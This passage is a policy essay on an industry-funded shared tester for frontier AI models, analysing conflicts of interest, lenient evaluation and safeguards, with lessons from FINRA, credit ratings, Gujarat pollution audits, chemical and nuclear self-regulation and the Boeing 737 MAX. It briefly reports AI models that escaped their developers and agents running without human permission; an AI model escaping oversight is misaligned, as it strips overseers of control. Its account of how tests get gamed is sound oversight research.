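Supporters reply that a well-designed body would let any developer join, leave smaller companies alone and publish its criteria for judging models. In a post archived by The Code, an unnamed author defending Anthropic's record says the company tries to make proposals that slow frontier developers and favour smaller competitors. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and the testing Anthropic has recommended to the government would be stricter for frontier models than for others.

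Exemptions answer much of the worry about start-ups, but they help less with a company that is about to catch up with the leaders. The leaders have most reason to fear that competitor, and it would face the full cost just as it became a threat. Open-model developers also worry that the threshold will be changed later. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes this reaction to the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress whose full licensing rules would apply only to very large companies. He dismisses the worry on the grounds that no law can deal with catastrophic risks and also promise that anyone may release any open model, whatever it can do. SAFA could at least give members outside the founding group a vote on changes to its thresholds and publish its reasons for them. This would matter even if SAFA never ran a test, because whoever sets the thresholds decides which companies bear the cost.

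Open membership is useful only if new members have some power. A small developer that can attend meetings but can't afford to send engineers to the working groups will have little influence on the standards. Companies can also abuse open membership, as the steel-pipe makers did when they filled a meeting with their own voters, so the body would need to limit how many votes any one interest can hold.

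A body that only writes standards can easily publish its criteria, but a testing body has to keep its questions secret. A company that failed would therefore have to take the result largely on trust from an organisation funded by its competitors. The body could publish its scoring rules and thresholds and let an outside panel, sworn to secrecy, examine the questions and order a retest. That would protect smaller developers better than published rules alone, but the panel's members would have to understand frontier testing and work for none of the companies involved.

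## How conflicts of interest would arise in a body paid for by labs

People have a conflict of interest when their job is to judge something fairly and they stand to gain or lose by the judgement. The conflict comes from their position, so a tester who owns shares in the company whose model she is testing has one even if every report she writes is accurate. According to MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy*, a conflict, or the appearance of one, does not imply wrongdoing. The university insists on eliminating some conflicts and works with researchers to manage others, which depends on researchers disclosing them fully and promptly.

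Good faith offers limited protection against conflicts of interest, because testing for dangerous capabilities involves many judgment calls. Testers have to decide when a model has had enough attempts, whether an odd run counts, and whether to spend another week improving the prompts. A tester who hopes for a low score may stop a little early, which makes it easy to miss a capability. Kahn cites Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who says that self-regulation necessarily leads to conflicts of interest. A shared body would have them, but so would every other available tester. These conflicts vary in how strong they are and how far rules can limit them.

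### Where the pressure would come from

Funding is the most obvious source of conflicts of interest. Suppose three labs each pay $30 million towards a shared body's yearly budget of $90 million and decide every year whether to renew. The body's director has to decide whether to fail a member's new model. If she thinks failing it would make the member 20 percentage points more likely to leave, the expected cost is $6 million of next year's income. If the member does leave, the body loses a third of its budget. The fee would matter little to the member, since $30 million is 0.06% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion.

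If the members commit to five years of funding, at $150 million each, a bad result in the first year no longer costs the body anything, because they have to pay either way. The pressure returns as renewal approaches, and by the fifth year the director faces roughly as much of it as she would without the commitment.

Suppose instead that one of the three has negotiated the right to leave at a year's notice. Its firm commitment is $30 million rather than $150 million, and a third of the budget is again at risk if the body fails its model. If it left, the other two would have to pay $45 million each a year to fill the gap, or accept a smaller body, while competing with a company that no longer submits its models. So they too have a reason to want the body to keep that member happy.

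Some staff would have existing ties to the labs. One of the people SAFA's founders considered for scientific adviser was Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. As adviser, he would advise on how to test OpenAI's models, and people could suspect favouritism if a ruling was lenient, or overcompensation if it was strict, however good his reasons were. The prospect of future jobs at labs may be a bigger source of conflict. Barnes, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, writes that METR needs people who might otherwise work at frontier labs and has to compete with what the labs pay. Testers at a shared body would know that its members were also their most likely next employers, and some might not want a reputation for being difficult.

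Staff who own shares in a lab have a direct financial stake in its test results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. If a tester owns $2 million of a lab's shares and a damaging report would lower the share price by 5%, she would lose $100,000 by writing it. An evaluator that works for one company can ask her to step aside. This works less well in a shared body, where she would also have to step aside from testing rivals' models because she may gain if their launches are delayed. The members' own holdings add another conflict, since Google is a large investor in Anthropic.

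Members could also bias every result before anybody runs a test, by influencing which risks the body looks for and what it counts as dangerous. UK AISI argues that outside evaluations are legitimate partly because the evaluators have no conflict of interest in choosing which risks to look for. Suppose the members of a shared body expect their next models to complete a simulated network attack in 40% to 55% of attempts. If their engineers help set the danger threshold, they will probably find 60% reasonable and be able to give technical reasons for it. Every model would then score below the threshold and pass, even though the staff ran the test correctly.

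Proposals for independent testing can leave developers some of this power too. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that the company tell the auditor which tests it would like. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. This gives evaluators something definite to check, but they would also need the right to add claims, because otherwise a developer could leave out any it can't support.

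Launch dates would put pressure on testers because people can see the harm from a delay but not from a missed capability. A member might submit a model ten days before its planned launch, and on the eighth day the model might reach step 28 of a 32-step attack. The testers might suspect that it could finish the attack with a better tool, but need two weeks to build one. Reporting 28 steps would be much easier than asking a company that pays their salaries to postpone its launch because of a suspicion.

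*Audit Cards* (2025) warns that selective reporting can make even a rigorous test misleading, and that companies have strong incentives to influence what auditors report. Companies can have some control over what is published even when they don't pay the evaluator. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, which takes no money from labs, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But they could redact non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

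METR says that its need for good working relationships affected its decisions, including which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and an evaluator can have good reasons for leaving out a weak claim. But comparing labs is one of the main purposes of a shared tester, and the labs that compare badly would be helping to fund it.

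The strongest pressure on evaluators may be that a company can withdraw their access. In the same pilot, METR let each company leave silently at any point before it had approved the use of its non-public information, because METR needed the companies to take part. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess, in a field with no uniform rules.

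A company can also make evaluators' access less useful without ending it. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will probably learn less from OpenAI's staff, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

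### What changes when rivals share a tester

A shared body has to please several customers that compete with one another, while a contractor has only one. Even if the body's own staff run every test, member labs may influence the results through board votes, engineers they lend, or comments on draft reports. They could use that influence to protect or restrain one another, or to hold back a rival.

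Members could come to protect each other without agreeing to do so. Suppose a month's delay costs a lab $150 million and brings each of its two fellow members $60 million in extra business. A member that pushes for an unjustified delay gains $60 million now, but loses $150 million if the rival later does the same to it. Pushing for the delay therefore loses money on average if the chance of retaliation is above 40%. Labs release several models a year, so the rival would normally have an opportunity to retaliate soon.

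The same threat also discourages justified objections. An engineer who suspects that a rival's model has a dangerous skill in biology knows that if he raises it, his own company's next model may be examined just as closely and might not pass. Members are most likely to go easy on one another when there are few of them, they expect to meet again, they can tell who objected, the results stay confidential, and the harm from a mistake would fall mainly on people outside the group.

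Members have reason to be strict if one company's disaster would hurt them all. The incidents of summer 2026 offer some evidence of this. Four companies had confirmed that their models escaped. Nvidia and xAI were not among them, yet both signed the White House accord, which NPR describes as addressing the public's concerns about AI. Making a promise is much easier than accepting a delay, though, so their signatures don't show that they would submit to strict tests.

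Whether members would want strict rules depends on how likely they think a disaster is. Suppose a serious incident at any of the three labs would cost every member $10 billion in lost business and new restrictions. The body is considering a rule that would delay each lab's next model by a month, costing each lab $150 million. If each delay lowers the chance of an incident by 2 percentage points, the three delays together save each member an expected $600 million, so all of them should want the rule. At 0.2 points per delay, the expected saving is only $60 million, and they should oppose it. They break even if each delay lowers the chance by half a point.

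Outsiders would put the break-even point much lower, because the members count only their own losses, not the harm to other people. The members could therefore have good reason to reject a rule that was well worth having for society. Their decisions would come closer to the public interest if victims could sue successfully, or if the members expected a disaster to bring harsh legislation. They would have less reason to be strict if customers blamed only the lab responsible and switched to other members.

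Members have more reason to use the tests against a rival that cannot retaliate. The obvious target is a newcomer with one model and no seat on the board, and the founders could be hard on it while still going easy on one another. A member that plans to leave, or that expects its next release to put it permanently ahead, also has less to fear from retaliation. Using the tests this way also requires that hostility be easy to disguise as caution. A vague standard such as "adequate elicitation" allows this, because a member can always ask for another week of tests.

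No shared body has yet tested frontier models, so nobody knows from experience which motive would be strongest. In a body with three founders and confidential results, the biggest danger inside the group seems to be that the founders would go easy on each other, since all of them would benefit and they would not have to arrange it.

### The conflicts other testers have

A developer that tests its own model has nearly all these conflicts at once. It pays the evaluators, who often hold its shares and know the launch date, and its managers decide what to publish. The advantage is that the evaluators have full access to the model and know how it works. Hardly anybody mistakes their results for an independent opinion, but people might trust a pass from a shared body more than they should.

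A contractor is further from the product, but a developer that dislikes its findings can hire somebody else. Apollo Research, a paid evaluator, describes how it tries to limit this problem in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo generally asks for fair market value for its work and refuses payment that depends on the outcome. It takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a company is excluded from that company's evaluation, and Apollo turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

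These rules prevent a lab from paying for a particular answer or slipping extra money to the evaluator through a grant, but they can't stop the evaluator from hoping for another contract. A shared body has an advantage here if its members must submit every frontier model, because none of them can take its next model to a more agreeable tester. It may also depend less on any single lab for income. A contractor that gets 60% of its revenue from one client is more exposed than a body that gets a third from each of three members, and a body with ten equal members would be less exposed still.

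Anthropic also uses Accenture as an evaluator. A large consulting firm probably needs the evaluation fee less than a small specialist does. But consulting firms often earn money by helping clients adopt AI systems, so they may have other reasons to stay on good terms with AI labs.

A non-profit can refuse the labs' money, as METR does. METR relies mainly on donations from foundations and individuals, and cannot accept any made or directed by employees of frontier developers. This rule is stricter than the one Barnes described earlier, when she wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR says it will disclose in its reports any conflict it cannot remove.

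METR refuses payment from the labs but still depends on them for access, and it uses their free tokens for research as well as evaluations. Relying on fundraising also limits whom it can hire while lab salaries keep rising. Apollo can grow with demand for its work, but only by taking money from the companies it assesses. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the evaluators need "a viable business model", and neither organisation has fully solved that problem.

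A government tester doesn't need the labs' money, but its government may want the national industry to win, which would give the tester a reason to be stricter with foreign models than with domestic ones. American and British officials found that China's Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in cyber capability. They may well have been right, but the American government would also welcome that finding. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and CNBC describes him as unwilling to hold back an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market. An American agency that blocked a domestic model would be acting against that policy. A shared body with members from several countries might be less partial to any one of them, though SAFA's founders are all American companies.

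### Safeguards and the gaps they leave

An independent majority on the board would prevent members from outvoting everyone else on thresholds, senior appointments and publication, but that majority can be fragile. If six of eleven seats were held by independents, and one of them began advising a member and voting with the industry, the industry would gain a six-to-five majority. The Council on Foreign Relations article calls the wider problem "composition drift", in which the interests of public-sector representatives change over time and the board moves away from public priorities. Somebody outside the industry would therefore have to appoint the independents, who would have to declare any new ties each year. Even then, the independents would depend on engineers to tell them whether a test was good enough, and many of those engineers would have come from member companies.

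A fixed levy weakens the link between a bad result and lost income, provided nobody can leave cheaply. In the earlier illustration, the contract could make a member that left after two years pay the remaining $90 million. Members could also extend the commitment by a year every year, so that the body always had several years of income committed. The levy would have to cover computing power and specialist staff as well as cash, because a member that supplies half the body's engineers can put pressure on it by calling them back, even if that member has paid all the money it owes.

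Limits on staff moves could address the conflict that arises when testers hope to work for a member company. The body could forbid testers to negotiate for jobs with a member while they work on its model, and make them wait a year before joining any member. The waiting period might be hard to enforce in California, where courts generally refuse to uphold contracts that stop people from taking another job. An agreement among members not to hire the body's staff could break competition law. Paying departing testers through a waiting period would be legally safer, though expensive. None of these measures would remove a tester's loyalty to a former employer, and people may not apply for a job that keeps them from the best-paid work in their field.

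The body would need a separate rule on shares owned by its staff. It could ban direct holdings in AI developers and require new staff to sell any they have. A complete ban on indirect holdings would be impractical, because most broad stock-market funds include Google's parent company. Shares in private companies can be hard to sell, so some good candidates would have to stay out of relevant decisions for a long time or turn the job down.

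A right to publish prevents a member from burying a report. It works best with a fixed date, because a report is much less useful to customers and the public if it appears a month after launch. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies submit a nearly final version at least a week before release and that the auditor commit to publishing its results at launch. If a company wanted the auditor to use particular tools, the auditor could run the test with those tools and in a standard setup, and report both scores. A week would still be too short for the testers in the earlier example, who needed two weeks to build a tool. Testers may also not make full use of a right to publish. METR was free to publish its pilot report but still chose its words with its relationships in mind.

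Random re-tests come closest to catching excessive leniency. A separate team would pick some of the body's results at random and repeat the tests, ideally with different tools and a bigger computing budget. If each model has a one in five chance of being re-tested, and the body has been too lenient with five models in a year, the chance that the team re-tests at least one of them is about 67%. If a re-test exposes the leniency only half the time, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 41%, which might still worry a director who cares about her reputation.

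Anyone repeating the body's tests would need to work for another organisation, perhaps a government institute, and would bring that organisation's conflicts of interest with them. They could examine a released model without special permission, but its public safeguards might hide what it can do, so repeating the tests properly would require the developer's cooperation. Re-tests also cannot correct a threshold that was too lenient, because a second team applying it would pass the same models.

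None of these safeguards gives the body a right to test a lab's next model. The founding contract could require members to submit every model above the threshold for the length of the levy, and the body could announce immediately when a member failed to. Labs would then be unable to withdraw silently, an option METR had to offer them. But a lab with a valuable enough model might accept the penalty and the bad publicity, and without a law the body could do nothing more to get access.

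## What industry-funded inspection has done in other fields

Companies in other industries have paid for their own inspection for decades, and their records are the closest evidence of how a shared AI tester might behave. Only one of the six cases here, on pollution auditors in India, includes a randomised experiment. In the others, researchers and official investigators had to work out afterwards how much the arrangement itself contributed to the results, good or bad.

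| Field | Who paid | Who inspected | Who could punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stockbrokers | Brokerage firms | FINRA's staff | FINRA, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | Companies selling the securities | Private rating agencies | Almost nobody, until a 2006 law gave the SEC limited powers over the agencies |
| Factories in Gujarat | The factory (in the trial, a central fund) | Private auditors | The state pollution regulator |
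| US chemical makers | Member companies | Each company, assessing itself | The trade association, by expelling members |
| US nuclear plants | Electricity companies | Industry staff and engineers from other plants | The federal regulator, and insurers through their prices |
| Boeing's 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing employees authorised by the government | The Federal Aviation Administration |

### FINRA and the label no firm received

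FINRA, Hassabis's model, has powers that SAFA's founders have not claimed. Firms that sell securities to the American public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine, suspend or expel them. It oversees more than 3,400 firms and 624,000 brokers, according to Financial Planning's *In FINRA's new crosshairs?*

Its critics say it uses these powers too gently. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, says its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to obey the rules.

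The dispute over the "restricted firm" label shows how hard it is to tell whether such criticism is fair. Every year FINRA counts complaints, disciplinary actions and similar events at each firm and looks for firms with far more than others of their size. It can require a restricted firm to set money aside, which helps customers who later win claims against the firm. From June 2023 the label was supposed to appear in BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database. *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms* (Rozen, 2024) reported that no firm had the label nine months later, citing a review by the consultancy SLCG. According to Kahn, SLCG also found at least 13 firms that should have received it.

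SLCG often testifies for investors who are suing brokers, so it has an interest in making FINRA look lax. The missing labels could also have an innocent explanation. In 2022 FINRA wrote to firms, giving them one chance to reduce their risk of being labelled by dismissing brokers with bad records within 30 days. Lawyers for the firms told Rozen that their clients had done all they could to stay clear of the rule. If so, the threat worked without FINRA having to label anyone. But FINRA had picked out 35 firms with bad five-year records when it proposed the rule in 2019, so it is a little surprising that none qualified. Dismissed brokers may also have moved to other firms. Settling the matter would require finding out where they went and whether complaints fell.

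Brokers complain of the opposite problem. Cetera, a network of brokerage firms, opposed publishing the label because it might do economic harm, according to FINRA's letter answering its critics. SIFMA, the industry's main trade group, gave the underlying rule qualified support because it might push firms to pay what they owed customers, according to another FINRA letter. The SEC approved publication anyway. InvestmentNews' *Broker-dealers sue FINRA, claim enforcement powers violate the Constitution* (2026) reports that two small firms sued FINRA in April 2026, claiming that its enforcement powers are unconstitutional and threaten to put them out of business. Both sides could be right if fines that barely affect a large firm can ruin a small one.

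A public regulator might not have done better. Bernard Madoff, who had held senior positions at FINRA's predecessor, ran a $65 billion fraud until 2008. The SEC, the public regulator, had received several detailed complaints about him and also failed to catch him.

FINRA's record shows that compulsory membership and a government supervisor do not guarantee strictness. An AI tester would also lack one of FINRA's advantages. FINRA judges firms largely by misconduct that has already happened, but the tester would have to judge what an unreleased model could do.

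### Credit ratings paid for by the seller

The Council on Foreign Relations article calls credit ratings the closest analogy to labs paying for their own evaluation. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that wanted to sell securities backed by home loans paid an agency such as Moody's to rate them. A triple-A rating meant the securities were almost certain to pay. The bank could approach several agencies and use the one it liked best. In 2011, the official US inquiry into the crisis reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

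That figure alone doesn't prove that the fees corrupted the ratings, because the agencies could have honestly underestimated how far house prices might fall. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises two studies that offer more direct evidence. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities assembled from other debts. The team that monitored existing ratings judged these securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades, so some of the agency's staff knew better. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Neither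 study was an experiment, but the two results together are hard to explain without the fees.

The reforms that followed still let companies choose and pay the firms that rated or audited them. In 2008 New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree to take payment upfront, so that an unwelcome rating no longer lost them the fee. The issuer could still use another agency next time. Congress had gone further with company auditors in 2002, when it created a private non-profit to decide who may audit public companies, investigate the auditors and fine them. This resembles the accreditation of AI evaluators. Three former heads of the SEC had also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

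Credit ratings are a good guide to what may happen when a lab hires its own evaluator. They are a weaker guide to an industry body that tests every member's models, because members could not choose another evaluator without leaving. Rating securities did resemble testing AI in that many of the securities were new and the agencies had little experience of how they behaved in a crash. Evaluators can more easily settle on the answer a client wants when nobody knows the right one.

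### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years running, and the regulator could withdraw the firm's licence for false reports. But factories that reported a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

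Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try something different. They began with 633 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that appeared to need an audit, and randomly chose half for a new system. After they removed factories that turned out not to need one, 473 remained, 233 under the new system and 240 under the old. The trial covered the audit years 2009 and 2010 and changed four things:

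- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year only, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

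Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers measure how bad ordinary audits were. For particles in chimney smoke, the auditors reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors reported 73% of the factories as just under the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, where a factory is legal but not suspiciously clean. The colleges found only 19% in that range.

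Across all pollutants, the share of readings reported as legal was about 29 percentage points higher for auditors under the old system than for the colleges. The new system cut this gap by 23 points, to about 5, so false reports of compliance fell by roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they also reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come only from the new system attracting more honest firms. Some cheating probably continued, because auditors under the new system still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' checks.

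A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that pollution was also lower at factories under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings usually vary). The clearest reductions were in water pollution, while the change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

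The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was only slightly above. Honest reports seem to have changed a factory's behavior when it had reason to fear the consequences.

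The results are hard to credit to any one of the four changes, because every factory in the new system got all four and the sample was too small to test them separately. The changes also depend on one another. If a factory can't choose its auditor but the fee is too low to pay for measurements, the auditor may still make up the numbers. If the fee rises but nobody checks the work, the auditor can keep the extra money. If checks are the only change, an auditor who hopes to be rehired still benefits from a reputation for leniency.

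There is some weak evidence about the effects of individual parts. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the old system. That suggests the bonus mattered, but its timing was not random, and something else may have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at factories under the old system after the colleges recently checked their work there, so the checks may have had an effect of their own. Neither result is enough to estimate how much of the improvement a regulator would get by copying only one part.

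The trial also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that results could be weaker over a longer period if, for instance, the people doing the checks began to collude with the auditors.

Of the six cases, the Gujarat trial is the most direct guide to designing an AI tester. Labs could pay into a fund that they do not control, an independent coordinator could assign an accredited evaluator to each model at random, and a second team could repeat some of the tests without warning the first. This would be harder to do with AI, because the Gujarat trial could draw on dozens of audit firms, while very few organisations can test a frontier model. If there were only two or three to choose from, a lab could guess its evaluator fairly often. Somebody also has to act on the reports. The Gujarat regulator could shut a factory, but no American authority has a comparable general power over AI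 models.

### Responsible Care and rules without penalties

The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself without penalties. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990 (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Trade associations tend to write such codes, as Nash observes in a chapter for the US National Academies, where the public thinks an industry is unsafe or lacks self-control, and frontier AI fits that description rather well.

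Responsible Care had ten principles and more than 100 management practices. It required companies to keep reducing their waste, for example, but let each decide by how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each year companies assessed their own progress and the chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

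Supporters hoped that embarrassment in front of other executives, shared values and advice from better-run companies would be enough. King and Lenox tested this by comparing members with non-members and concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. They also point out that such a programme can hide careless companies. If careful and careless companies carry the same badge, outsiders find it harder to tell them apart, which gives careless companies a good reason to join.

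A weakness of their comparison is that companies chose whether to join the association, and those that joined may already have been finding it harder to cut pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. For each plant, they used facts about the company's other plants to predict whether the company would join. For example, if local pressure in New Jersey makes a company join, its plant in Louisiana enters the programme too, even though nothing has changed in Louisiana. The method assumes that the company doesn't transfer cleaner technology from one plant to the other.

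They found that members' plants did not reduce their pollution relative to comparable plants. In some versions of the analysis, members' air pollution, weighted by toxicity and adjusted for workforce size, rose by 7% to 9% relative to non-members'. The average plant was reducing that figure by about 6% a year, so joining would have cancelled more than a year of progress. Workforce size is an imperfect measure of a plant's output, but the finding of no reduction from membership held under several measures.

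Members did not accept that the programme had failed. The manufacturer Georgia-Pacific still considered it effective, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The association introduced outside certification from 2002, and Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, later praised the programme's compulsory compliance and audits. The studies above cover the years before outside certification, so they don't show whether it fixed the problem.

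Responsible Care is the closest match to a SAFA that writes standards but cannot enforce them. It also shows the risk of certifying a developer's procedures without checking its results.

### Nuclear plants that could bankrupt one another

America's nuclear electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They fund it through membership dues. Teams of INPO staff and engineers from other companies visit each plant roughly every two years, watch people work and grade what they see. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it shows them to the chief executives of the member companies.

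INPO has a good reputation despite the apparent risk that its members will protect one another, partly because of the organisations around it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant and stations its own inspectors at each one. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry's insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums, so a bad grade costs a company money even if the public never hears of it. Federal law also makes the owners of all the reactors share the bill, up to a limit, if an accident at one of them causes more damage than its own insurance covers. Each company therefore has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants.

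Emergency shutdowns became much less common at American plants in the 1980s and 1990s, and no American plant has since had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island. It is unclear how much of this improvement INPO caused, because the Commission tightened its own rules in the same years and every operator belonged to INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that the lack of non-members for comparison makes such programmes hard to evaluate in concentrated industries generally. Inspections by both organisations also failed to catch serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid leaking for years had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

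AI labs could copy INPO's visits and closed meetings much more easily than the conditions that made them effective. When INPO began, most of its member companies sold electricity in protected territories, so visiting engineers usually didn't work for a competitor. AI labs compete directly for customers, and visiting engineers could see a rival's unreleased products. The labs also have no shared insurer that raises premiums after a bad test and no law that makes them all pay for one lab's disaster. Governments could create both, and if INPO is a guide, these might do more to keep an industry body strict than any rule about who sits on its board.

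### Boeing staff acting for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new airliner, but it has long authorised manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing paid the people who did this for the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without the pilots' input and relied on a single sensor at a time. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

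The FAA had the power to stop the aircraft but did not fully understand the software. In 2020 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development without submitting certification documents that described the change. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. AI developers can create the same problem if they keep training a model after it has been tested.

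The same year, a House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes reported that several of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. The pilot judged that the delay could have been catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that these employees had told the FAA. It also published a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had seen potential "undue pressure".

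Conflicts among the authorised employees were only part of the problem. Even an independent inspector can fail if the company misleads it, and Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what pilots needed to learn about the aircraft.

The safety record under delegation had also been very good. No large American passenger airline had a fatal accident between February 2009 and April 2018, and the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees throughout. When Congress reformed the system in 2020, it kept delegation but gave the FAA a say over which employees could act for it, and introduced penalties for managers who interfered with them. The case is most relevant to labs that test their own models, and to any version of SAFA that would let a developer run the tests on SAFA's behalf. It is less relevant to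 a body with its own testers, unless the body borrows them from the lab whose model they are testing.

### What the better arrangements had in common

The reformed audits in Gujarat worked better than the old ones, and INPO probably helped make nuclear plants safer. In both cases, inspectors checked the sites in person, the company they were inspecting could not replace them with someone more lenient, and somebody with real power could act on what they found. Responsible Care had none of these features in its early years. The rating agencies did their own analysis, but sellers could take their business to another agency. With the 737 MAX, the FAA could act but lacked information that people at Boeing had.

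The old system in Gujarat shows that a regulator needs reliable reports as well as the power to punish. The regulator could already punish both factories and auditors, and it had closed factories or cut off their electricity. But it believed the audit reports were unreliable, so it hardly used them. The trial added a second measurement by somebody with no reason to please the factory, which made the reports useful. An AI agency with the power to block releases would be just as weak if it had to rely on test reports that nobody checked.

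FINRA fits the pattern badly because it has its own examiners, legal powers and a government supervisor, and its members cannot choose another inspector. If its critics are right, it has the means to be strict but is unwilling to use them. An organisation that depends on an industry for its money and much of its expertise may come to share its members' view of the industry's problems. FINRA's defenders would say that the critics notice only the cases where it failed to act. The argument over the missing labels partly supports each side.

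INPO has succeeded despite breaking rules that many people would want an AI tester to follow. It keeps its grades secret, the industry pays for it, and engineers from member companies take part in the inspections. Secrecy and industry money may therefore do less harm when a regulator is watching and every member stands to lose from one member's accident. But INPO is only one case, and nobody knows how well it would have done without the Commission.

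Duflo and colleagues consider whether reputation could replace a regulator, since an evaluator known for honesty could charge more. They think this is most likely to work where there are few inspectors, each with a name to protect, but add that recent American history suggests even then reputation is not enough without oversight. The three large agencies that dominated credit ratings before 2008 all had reputations to lose.

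### Known hazards and settled methods

The most important difference between these cases and AI is that the inspectors mostly knew what to look for and how to measure it. Gujarat limited particles to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. An auditor and a college could test the same chimney with similar equipment a few days apart, and if the auditor's readings were repeatedly lower, somebody was probably cheating. INPO's teams could compare a plant with dozens of others, and FINRA can count complaints. But there is no settled science of how to assess frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article.

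This makes it harder to copy the most useful part of the Gujarat trial. Suppose one team reports that a model cannot complete a simulated network attack, and a second team gets it to do so. The first team may have been lenient, but it may also have had worse tools or less luck. If both teams fail, they may have missed the same capability. Paying evaluators to agree with the second team, as the trial did, could make matters worse, because two teams that both stop early will agree. A bonus for finding a capability that the other team missed would be safer, as long as someone checked that the model had not cheated.

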